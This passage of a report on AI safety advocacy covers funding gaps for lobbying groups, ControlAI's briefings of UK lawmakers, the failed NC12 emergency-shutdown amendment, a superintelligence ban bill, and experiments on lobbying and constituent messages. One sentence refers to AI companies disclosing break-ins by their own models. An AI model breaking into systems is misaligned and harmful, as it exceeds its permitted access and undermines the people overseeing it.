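The arithmetic favours Green-Lowe by a wide margin if research matters only through advocates, people can switch jobs easily and additional advocacy does good. His critics dispute all three assumptions. Researchers can influence AI companies and government agencies without a lobbyist, and a study showing that a proposal would backfire may be valuable because it stops advocates from promoting it.

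Switching jobs is also hard. Green-Lowe accepted that lobbying suits outgoing people who can read strangers well, while research attracts people who like to work alone, but he thought six months of retraining would still be worthwhile. CAIP's experience suggests otherwise, because it struggled to put people in suitable jobs, and the candidates it attracted with lower salaries in 2024 had "serious and obvious problems". According to the former CAIP researcher, most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience. More than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research in 2025, but none trained them specifically for advocacy. Funders who wanted to reverse the ratio quickly would probably not find enough good candidates to use all their money.

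### The risk of doing harm

Advocates might win a law that sets up a badly designed system of regulation, which could last for decades because Congress rarely repeals a law completely. Green-Lowe used the same fact to justify working on Congress, since a good law would last too. Writing an expiry date into a bill reduces the danger, but supporters then have to win the argument again when the law expires.

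The seriousness of this worry depends on how much anyone knows about which policies would help. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that people concerned about AI disagreed on whether speeding up its development was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Green-Lowe thought it was too late to be tentative. An AI company's chief executive gains a great deal from an early release and bears little of the harm if it goes wrong, so requiring a second opinion from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator would very likely help. That is a good argument for having some regulation, but it is less useful to a lobbyist choosing between two drafts of a bill, and aides need a specific text.

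Some funders worried that a weak advocacy group would use up attention that a better one needed. This could well happen if the average aide really has only half an hour a year for AI. But attention can also grow. Foster, the congressman who visited CAIP's demonstrations, later attended other AI safety events, although he may already have been interested in the subject.

At least one case supports the fear that advocacy will turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Advocates took their proposals to the Biden administration because it held power and Congress seemed unlikely to act. Some of those proposals went into the 2023 executive order on AI, and critics of the strategy say this was enough to turn Republicans against a subject they had been fairly neutral on. Green-Lowe found that Republican aides were still open to discussing catastrophic risks in 2025 and were mostly waiting for the Trump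 administration to take a position. He concluded from the order that groups should back only proposals with public supporters in both parties.

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) treats partisanship as less of a risk and argues that donors should fund groups on both the left and the right. It holds that a politician can benefit from taking up a popular cause without harming the cause. President Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan attack because tariffs were unpopular, and many right-wing commentators agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders when he opposed Flock's surveillance cameras. These examples all concern issues that voters already cared about and understood. They are less relevant to a technical bill that few people have heard of, which voters and legislators may have little basis for judging except which party supports it. The advice therefore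 makes more sense for public campaigns about AI risk in general than for a bill on reporting standards.

### How funders affect the division

Small groups get most of their money from a few funders, so they don't make these choices freely. The former CAIP researcher reviewed the grants that seven AI safety funders had made public by 2025. Only the Survival and Flourishing Fund had repeatedly supported 501(c)(4) groups. Open Philanthropy had listed one such grant, to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Future of Life Institute had recently made one to Encode. The other four had listed none, though some funders don't publish all their grants.

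The researcher's best guess was that direct advocacy received $20 million of roughly $800 million in annual AI safety funding, or about 2.5%, with a likely range of 1% to 15%. This share isn't comparable with Green-Lowe's ratio because the $800 million includes technical research, which he left out.

The loss of the tax deduction explains part of the shortage. Many foundations, corporate matching schemes and donor-advised funds can't give to a 501(c)(4). (A donor-advised fund is an account that gives the donor a tax deduction immediately and pays out to charities later.) The researcher estimated that this puts about 38% of US giving out of reach. Charities that pass money on can send only limited sums to 501(c)(4)s. Manifund, a website that collects donations for projects, offered to send CAIP at least $50,000 but wasn't sure it could send $400,000. Green-Lowe thought a charity could have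 done about 40% of CAIP's work and had applied to set one up, but CAIP ran short of money while the IRS was still considering the application.

Tax law can't be the whole explanation, because grassroots groups are short of money even when they are charities, according to Gates. Funders' backgrounds may matter too. The former CAIP researcher found that the major funders employed about four academic researchers for every expert in advocacy, and people tend to trust work they know how to judge. A funder can read a research paper within months of paying for it, whereas a lobbying group may need years of meetings before Congress takes up a suitable bill, and often can't reveal what was said in them.

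Many grants also come with a theme. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited applications in autumn 2026 for about $10 million to study and promote the role of countries other than the United States and China. Most grants were to be $100,000 to $2 million. A group working on Congress would have to add a project on other countries to qualify, and a grant at the top of that range would exceed CAIP's annual budget. A nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is putting $10 million into journalism about AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). This could increase coverage of AI risk without any campaign group hiring a press officer. A group that knows such money is coming might reasonably spend less on media itself, although it would not control what the journalists write.

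Slow payment causes trouble even when a funder approves a grant. In May 2025 CAIP had enough money for one more month, but the Future of Life Institute was due to announce its grants in June and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably not pay until September or October. The Astralis Foundation promised final decisions within eight weeks, which would also have been too late. Gates wants funders to move in "weeks, not months", partly because groups that are always short of money become too cautious to attempt anything ambitious. Delays hurt mobilisation most because volunteers need months to learn the subject before they can recruit others, while a lobbyist who already knows the right aides can start work as soon as the money arrives.

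### Money from the AI companies

Much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic did in autumn 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall That Has Nonprofits* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The 5% alone is worth about $48 billion, according to Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*.

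Most of this money will go to causes unrelated to AI law. But if advocacy received 0.1% of Berger's $40 billion, that would be $40 million a year, twice the total that the former CAIP researcher estimated for 2025. Companies often bar employees from selling shares for up to six months after a listing, so groups might receive little of the money before spring 2027.

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of AI safety funding, has grown too close to the AI companies. Someone whose fortune is in Anthropic shares would lose money if Congress banned superintelligence, but might lose little from a law on reporting incidents. Even if everyone acts in good faith, this could steer donations towards groups with modest demands, which can rely more on private lobbying, and away from groups such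 as PauseAI that try to build public pressure. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported PauseAI, even though its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

The new money could also disappear. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked about five people with experience in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that the AI model Claude had estimated 10%, and that their own guess would be higher, if anything. Chen suspects that established donors such as Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so a group could lose its old and new funders at the same time. One respondent thought this might not matter much, because AI safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled, but the group would still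 have salaries to pay. With CAIP's costs, it would need about $800,000 in the bank to last six months without new grants, more than five times what CAIP had when it made its appeal.

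## Direct lobbying: how briefings win support and what that support is worth

ControlAI started contacting British politicians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. Sixteen months later, 125 had signed its statement on the dangers of superintelligence. Its staff have published much of their method, so the campaign shows unusually clearly what direct lobbying can do for a small group.

### From a cold email to a signature

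Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 lawmakers for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that ControlAI began with politicians who had shown an interest in AI. That was slow and reached few people, so ControlAI started emailing lawmakers with no known interest. More of them agreed to meet than García Martínez had expected. Those who didn't reply often just had full inboxes, so polite reminders were worth sending, and some recipients were grateful for them.

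A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. Roughly 80–85% of the politicians knew little about AI beyond occasionally using a chatbot. MPs typically have three to five aides, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so hardly anyone in these offices has time to study AI.

García Martínez shows lawmakers a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A lawmaker who might dismiss the claim from an unknown campaigner tends to take it more seriously after seeing who signed the statement. The rest of the pitch covers how little developers understand about the systems they train, and the safety tests that bridges, medicines and aircraft have to pass. García Martínez avoids jargon because politicians who sign will have to defend the decision in their own words.

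Some of the briefing material comes from the other two channels. ControlAI brings a YouGov poll in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. It also brings recent press articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep. A group that did no media work could still bring articles if journalists were covering the subject.

At the end of the meeting, ControlAI asks the politician to support the campaign and, ideally, to introduce a colleague. García Martínez gives little weight to compliments, since politicians rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. Signing on to the campaign, making introductions and offering to host an event in Parliament are better evidence of support. ControlAI then encourages supportive politicians to speak publicly and raise the issue in Parliament.

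The text lawmakers sign, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, is milder than the group's own position and doesn't mention a ban. It refers to the experts' warning about extinction, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep their own party's promise. Even so, people had told ControlAI at the start that lawmakers would never sign anything so strongly worded.

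By May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had met García Martínez had signed. A year later the share was 48.5%, according to lgonza, who co-wrote an assessment of the campaign in May 2026. ControlAI had held at least 160 meetings by then, so about 78 lawmakers had signed after a briefing. If the first 70 meetings produced about 23 of those signatures, matching the earlier one-in-three rate, then about 60% of the lawmakers briefed later signed. The team may have improved its pitch, or news about AI may have made the argument easier to make. Some of the first 70 may also have signed after May 2025, in which case the improvement was smaller than these figures suggest.

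Nearly 50 of the 125 signatures therefore didn't result from a briefing. An estimated 5 to 10 of these came from emails that constituents sent with ControlAI's online tool. The other lawmakers presumably signed in reply to an email from ControlAI or before their meeting started, since the 48.5% excludes both.

### Persuading lawmakers or helping them

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered an explanation for why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Legislators support more causes than they have time to work on. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and news of how colleagues plan to vote lets a sympathetic legislator do more for a cause they share. Older theories, which held that groups buy votes with campaign donations or win over undecided legislators with information, do not explain this focus on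 allies very well.

Hall and Deardorff treated lobbying as a budget problem for the legislator, who divides limited time and staff between issues according to how much he or she values progress on each. Persuasion would change those preferences, whereas a subsidy lets the same effort achieve more on the lobbyist's issue without changing them. The subsidy works like a matching grant, because the legislator's office has to do some work of its own to use the help.

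In a simplified version, an aide spends h hours on AI and a lobbyist adds m hours of useful work for each one, so the office gets h × (1 + m) hours of work. If m is 3, an office willing to spend five hours gets twenty, but an office that won't spend any gets nothing, however good the help is. The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their allies and largely ignore opponents and the indifferent.

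ControlAI's recruitment doesn't fit this prediction well. It wrote to lawmakers who mostly had no position on superintelligence, and about half of those it briefed then took one in public, which looks like persuasion. But lawmakers who gave 45 minutes to an unknown group worried about human extinction may have been sympathetic already, and on such a new issue they may not yet have had a reason to say so. To tell whether the briefings changed minds, ControlAI would have needed to leave a randomly chosen group of lawmakers uncontacted for comparison.

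ControlAI's work with supporters after they sign fits the theory much better. It helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and its most active ally in the Commons, draft a long amendment to a government bill, and later wrote an entire bill for him to introduce. Few backbench offices could have produced either without help. A small group can draft as well as the AI companies that outspend it, and it needs only a few active allies to make use of its drafting. Once it has those allies, another day spent on their amendments may be worth more than another ten signatures.

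### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians with eight other British campaigns, and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclosed these ties and published their figures so that others could check them.

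ControlAI won 125 signatures in 16 months, or about 94 a year. It had about three full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) lobbying UK lawmakers, so it won about 31 signatures a year per FTE. The table gives the same calculation for the other campaigns, using the assessment's estimates of how many staff each had working on Parliament.

| Campaign and start date | What supporters did | Supporters and period | Per year | Per year per FTE |
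|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | Signed a statement | 125 parliamentarians, 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers, 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs, 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs, 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
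| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | Signed open letters | About 50 MPs, 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Results UK, 1986 | Joined all-party groups on its issues | 375 parliamentarians, 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Joined a caucus | 80 current members, 15 years | 5 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign, 2025 | Signed a pledge | 1,152 local councillors, 2 months | – | – |
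| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | Pledged their votes | 223,737 voters, 12 months | – | – |

Only the Big Ask recruited parliamentarians faster than ControlAI overall. But Zero Hour may have matched or beaten ControlAI's rate per lobbyist, depending on whether it had one or two people working on Parliament.

ControlAI also compares less well when only Westminster signatories are counted. Zero Hour counted only MPs and peers, but 32 of ControlAI's signatories sit in the devolved legislatures and have no vote at Westminster. ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatures come to 70 a year, or 23 per lobbyist, which is near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. About half of the 93 are MPs, so ControlAI signed up roughly 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour signed up its 192 MPs at the same rate, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 in a single year.

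Some of the other comparisons mean very little. Dividing Results UK's current supporters by its 40 years doesn't show how quickly it could recruit if it tried. Greenpeace was collecting pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors. The eight campaigns were also hand-picked for the assessment after ControlAI had its results. They were well known and fairly successful, which is harder on ControlAI than a random selection would have been, but a different eight could have changed its ranking.

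Their best argument is that ControlAI had the hardest subject. When it began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act and adopted a net zero target. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, and before it launched, a poll had found 61% support for a referendum.

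But a new subject also has advantages. No party had a firm position on superintelligence, so MPs could sign without defying their party, and no rival campaign was collecting signatures. ControlAI may find it harder to recruit MPs if superintelligence becomes a party-political issue.

Campaigns also differ in what they ask lawmakers to commit to. Zero Hour asked them to back a particular bill, which gives critics something specific to attack. An MP gives up almost nothing by signing a Commons motion, as the Big Ask's supporters did, yet that campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a post that presented ControlAI as effective, objected that the post's only evidence was signatures, and counted only 35 MPs among the 112 people who had signed at that point.

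Each signature at least took little staff time. Three lobbyists working for 16 months put in four years of work between them, or about seven working days per signature. Including all of ControlAI's 9 to 15 staff would raise that to between 21 and 35 days. That range is too high, because many of those staff were working on media or other countries, but the seven-day figure leaves out the people who made the polls, articles and email tool that the lobbyists relied on.

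### Access to ministers

ControlAI mostly lobbies backbench MPs and peers, while the AI industry lobbies ministers. According to lgonza, official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025 record at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week, and ControlAI had none. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind met that department's ministers 37 times, more than the 28 meetings held by all organisations from outside the industry combined.

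lgonza points out that the comparison isn't like for like, since it sets the industry's meetings with ministers against a group that concentrates on Parliament. Britain doesn't publish MPs' meetings, so nobody can count how often companies meet backbenchers. The 530 also cover everything ministers and companies discuss under the heading of AI, and a conversation about investment counts the same as one about safety law. The imbalance still matters, given how far ministers control which British bills pass. More than 90 signatures at Westminster can make ministers pay attention to an issue, but they don't give ControlAI a say when officials are deciding what the government will accept.

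### From signatures to parliamentary action

ControlAI credits its supporters with two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords. Lord Fairfax secured one on 8 January 2026, in which the opening speaker feared that there may be only about five years left to act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such debates normally end without a vote, but a minister must state the government's position in public, which campaigners can then quote and challenge.

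The first attempt to change the law came on 18 March 2026, when Sobel proposed New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it. Even if all eleven had already signed ControlAI's statement, they made up only about a quarter of the MPs who had.

NC12 would have allowed the government to give itself powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency (full text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). It defined an emergency as a security or operational failure that an AI system had contributed to and that had a reasonable likelihood of causing catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament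 within seven days, and companies could have challenged it in the High Court. The clause would also have required a report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". ControlAI had hoped it would become the first law to define superintelligence.

MPs debated the bill on 16 June. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to accept NC12. He said the bill already let the government order a regulated organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it if a compromised network threatened national security. Sobel asked for a meeting about it and Narayan agreed, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

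MPs never voted on NC12, but they did vote on three other amendments that the government opposed. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the results. The closest lost by 246 votes to 162, so 43 MPs would have had to switch sides to reverse it. About that many MPs across all parties had signed ControlAI's statement. But some signatories were opposition MPs, and the Labour ones would have had to rebel against their own government, which is far more than they had agreed to by signing. A meeting with the minister was probably worth more to Sobel than losing a vote heavily.

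The argument resumed in September. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Members of the House of Lords then called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected a "kill switch" within days, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

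In October, however, the government added its own AI measures to the same bill. An amendment of 19 October was meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised a new government clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused to cooperate.

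ControlAI didn't get its shutdown power, but the government moved a long way from Narayan's position in June that existing powers were enough. NC12 may have helped by raising the problem with ministers early and showing that MPs from several parties cared about it. But the AI companies' disclosures of break-ins by their own models would have worried ministers and given them reason to act even without Sobel's proposal.

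### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict work leading towards it, and punish offenders with large fines or prison. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

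Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for the government's support. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of support than the original statement because it endorses a ban and a specific bill. It suggests that many lawmakers who first support regulation will go further when ControlAI asks them to.

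On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had already refused to support a ban and would consider only narrower measures aimed at national security. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law but gives the bill little priority afterwards. The next stage was scheduled for 13 November, a Friday reserved for backbenchers' bills, when those low on the list often get no debate. The bill is therefore mainly a way to gather supporters and publicity for a ban.

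### The same method in other countries

ControlAI has used the same approach in Canada, the United States and Germany with far fewer staff. According to lgonza, one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or about 133 a year. The British team averaged about 40 meetings a year per lobbyist, but its staff also had to look after existing supporters and work on debates and amendments, so the difference doesn't show that the Canadian lobbyist was three times as good. The British average may be a better guide to what a lobbyist can manage once a campaign is established.

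Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, credits the group's Canadian work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Two people from ControlAI testified, as did experts from other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute. Anyone can check who testified, but it's harder to know whether the committees would have held hearings without ControlAI's work. In Germany, ControlAI also had one employee by March 2026. Andrea reports no parliamentary action there, and gives only a combined total for Canada and Germany, which rose from about 50 lawmakers to more than 100 in two months.

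In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, using the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Most of the people it briefed were therefore aides, who can recommend a position to their boss but can't take one in public. ControlAI asks Congress to support a global ban on superintelligence and won't support policies that it thinks fail to address the risk of extinction, such as a moratorium on AI data centres. This keeps its message consistent but rules out some alliances with people who oppose data centres for other reasons.

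On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Pinsent Masons thinks the bill has little chance while Republicans control Congress. ControlAI had been briefing Congress on a ban for more than a year by then, but other groups and several prominent AI scientists had also been calling for limits, so the briefings alone don't show that ControlAI was responsible for the bill.

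### What research on other issues has found

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues examined whether better-funded lobbyists usually win. They studied 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington between 1999 and 2002, and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They selected the issues at random, but gave those that attracted more lobbying a greater chance of being included.

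Money was a poor predictor of success. The side that spent more on lobbying won about 52% of the time, compared with about 78% for the side with more allies high up in government. Only a minority of the issues had a clear imbalance in such allies, however. On nearly 60% of the issues, nothing had changed after four years.

These results are only partly encouraging for groups that the AI industry outspends by fifty to one. Policy tends to stay as it is, which makes it harder for groups to win a new law and helps opponents of regulation. ControlAI also lacks the kind of allies who made the most difference, since most of its supporters are backbenchers and peers. The study can't show that money has no effect, either. Wealthy interests may already have shaped existing policy in their favour or kept an issue from coming up at all, and neither would appear as a win in a sample of active disputes.

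Political donations can help people get meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a liberal advocacy group seeking meetings between its members and 191 congressional offices. All the members who would attend had donated to political campaigns. The group's emails told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. A member of Congress or a chief of staff agreed to meet 2.4% of the time when the attendees were described as constituents and 12.5% of the time when they were described as donors. Across a wider range of senior officials, those described as donors were three to four times as likely to get a meeting.

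Because the offices were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that mentioning donations improved access. But it comes from only one organisation, and Kalla and Broockman measured who attended the meetings, not what legislators did afterwards. A group with no donors to mention would be wise to expect junior aides at first and plan for repeated requests.

A meeting may not change much either. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2024), Michael Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer reported four experiments in two US state legislatures. Lobbyists were assigned a random set of legislators to target, and the researchers compared these legislators with the others. Lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' support.

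Experiments are the most direct test of whether lobbying changes legislators' positions, but legislatures are so small that experiments can miss useful effects. Suppose a state legislature has 150 members, lobbyists target half, and a fifth would support the bill anyway. Chance alone could produce a 13-percentage-point difference in support between the two halves. ControlAI won the support of 48.5% of the lawmakers who agreed to a briefing, but experiments normally count everyone the lobbyists set out to reach. Of all the UK lawmakers ControlAI wrote to, about 8.9% gave their support. An experiment in a single state legislature would probably miss an effect of that size.

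Other experiments have found effects. Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) found that briefings from a legislative staffer made state legislators more likely to cosponsor bills. His *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) found that legislators also took cues from briefed colleagues who shared their office, which gives some support to ControlAI's habit of asking for introductions and publishing its list of supporters. But legislators probably trust their own staff more than an outside campaigner, so an advocacy group's briefings probably won't work as well.

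The setting may also matter. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose and colleagues worked with lobbyists who met some legislators socially and others in their offices, with the setting again assigned at random. The social meetings won more support. A small nonprofit may struggle to use this finding, because hospitality costs money and gift rules limit what lobbyists can pay for.

These persuasion studies all measured whether legislators would support a position or a bill. If Hall and Deardorff are right, much of the benefit of lobbying comes from helping existing supporters get more done, which a count of votes or cosponsors can miss. To test that, researchers would have to randomly choose which willing sponsors receive drafting help and which do not. Sobel was the only MP ready to lead on ControlAI's amendment and bill, so the group could hardly have withheld its help.

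## Constituent calls, emails and meetings

Congressional aides kept asking the Center for AI Policy which part of the public it represented. A group can answer by getting voters to write to, call or visit their legislators. Researchers have used randomised experiments to test the effect of some of these messages on real votes.

### What a message tells a lawmaker

Lawmakers learn from voters' messages that an issue exists and, when staff count the messages, roughly how many constituents care about it. They can also see how much effort each sender made. Someone who takes a morning off work to visit an office probably cares enough to remember the lawmaker's vote at the next election, but people who click "send" on a ready-made email may forget they sent it. One chief of staff interviewed for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021) recalled replying to a constituent who then denied having written.

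That study drew on interviews with 18 senior congressional staff and a survey of 101. Offices log calls, letters and emails in a database by topic and position, and many filter out messages from people outside the district. Before a vote, staff often check the balance of opinion. In the House, emails from advocacy campaigns arrive through a separate channel, which may make them easier to discount.

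In an experiment within the survey, staff imagined receiving 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill, with similar or different wording. They rated how likely they were to mention the letters to their boss on a four-point scale. Their ratings were 0.92 points higher for 20 letters than for 2, but only 0.44 points higher for 200 than for 20, a difference that could have been chance. Similar wording lowered ratings by 0.49 points, about half the gain from having 20 letters instead of 2. The staff were answering about an imaginary bill, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part.

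The Monkey Cage's *How constituent contact matters in the U.S. Congress* (2013) describes interviews with more than 80 House members and senior staff, which found that letters, emails and calls shape how legislators see their districts. A member who gets no mail about AI may wrongly conclude that their constituents aren't worried about it.

Officials also discount people who disagree with them. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) describes an experiment in which local officials rated the writer of an email about the minimum wage. They thought less of writers who disagreed with them, but were more likely to believe that such a writer understood the issue if the email summarised a study. An AI group could easily add a summary of a study to its letter, although a hundred letters citing the same study would look like form letters.

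### From a mailing list to an inbox

In a 2018 survey cited by the economist Lucy Page, only 23% of Americans said they had written to a politician in the past year, so a group needs a long list of supporters to produce a useful number of messages. According to lgonza, ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter in the UK and the rest in the United States. The UK subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, so at most about one in five had written.

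The wording of a request can greatly change how many people act. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han with the 3,750 members of a healthcare reform group. A standard email persuaded 3.7% to sign a pledge. An email that mentioned the member's past contact with the group persuaded 8.9%, and one that quoted the member's survey answers persuaded 11%.

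Frightening people may be a poor way to get them to act. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed about 100,000 people on behalf of an environmental group. Adding a paragraph on how climate change threatened the reader's food or health made readers more concerned, but reduced petition signatures by 15% and 13% respectively. In a later experiment of similar size, describing the health benefits of clean energy increased signatures, while describing current harms reduced them. Nobody knows whether warnings of human extinction have the same effect, but a group with a large mailing list could test this by sending two versions of an email.

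The group then has to get each message to the right office, which letter tools do by matching the sender's postcode or address to a lawmaker. ControlAI has roughly 150,000 American subscribers, an average of about 345 per House district. If they responded at the rates in Han's experiment, a standard appeal would produce an average of 13 messages per district and the most personal appeal 38. Staff in the survey rated 20 letters as much more significant than 2, but there was no detectable difference between 20 and 200, so improving the appeal's wording could matter more than doubling the list.

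Signing a petition takes less effort than contacting a lawmaker directly, so each signature gives the lawmaker less information. Early signatures help attract more, though. Researchers randomly assigned 400 Change.org petitions to display 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures, and those displaying higher numbers then collected somewhat more signatures, according to Magee. On the UK Parliament's petition site, the government responds at 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers a debate at 100,000. ControlAI's UK list could supply enough signatures for a response but not for a debate to be considered.

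### The field experiments

Two randomised experiments have tested whether messages from constituents change legislators' votes. In the first, published in 2009, Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition asked supporters to email only one group. The emails increased support in two important votes by about 20 percentage points. Each legislator received only about three emails on average, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the cost-effectiveness of such campaigns.

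The second experiment concerned a Michigan bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and put those who agreed to help straight through to their legislator's office. Legislators who were due to get calls were 11–12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, according to *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015). The effect did not vary detectably with the number of calls, the legislator's party or how safe the seat was.

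Both studies were small. If half of the 120 New Hampshire legislators received emails and about half would have supported the bill anyway, chance alone could produce a gap of 18 points. Adjusting for party and past votes narrows that margin, but the true effect could still be well below 20 points. The Michigan study was also too small to show that 65 calls are no better than 22. It does suggest that the first few calls have most of the effect, perhaps because state legislators rarely hear from anyone about minor bills.

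A third experiment tested whether legislators respond to public opinion when they know what it is. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave district results to a random half of the legislature. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, found a coding error in his own reanalysis of the experiment and withdrew its conclusion, which had suggested that the information also spread to colleagues and that its full effect was nearly twice as large.

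Later work on sharing opinion data with legislators has been less encouraging. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' views. Only 11% opened it in one experiment and 2.3% in another, and those who did were no better at judging local opinion. Kalla and Porter measured what legislators believed, not how they voted, so this wasn't an exact replication. Still, a group that pays for district polling would be wise to hand over the results in person. *Writing Your Representatives* found no randomised trials of constituent messages beyond the New Hampshire and Michigan ones, so the experimental evidence for emails and calls comes from one bill in each state.

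### Would it work on an AI bill in Congress?

Bergan expected calls to have less effect on issues that were more publicised and polarising than the Michigan bill. Few people were following that bill, and the parties hadn't taken clear positions on it. AI is constantly in the news and its developers lobby heavily, but many members of Congress still have no fixed view on superintelligence.

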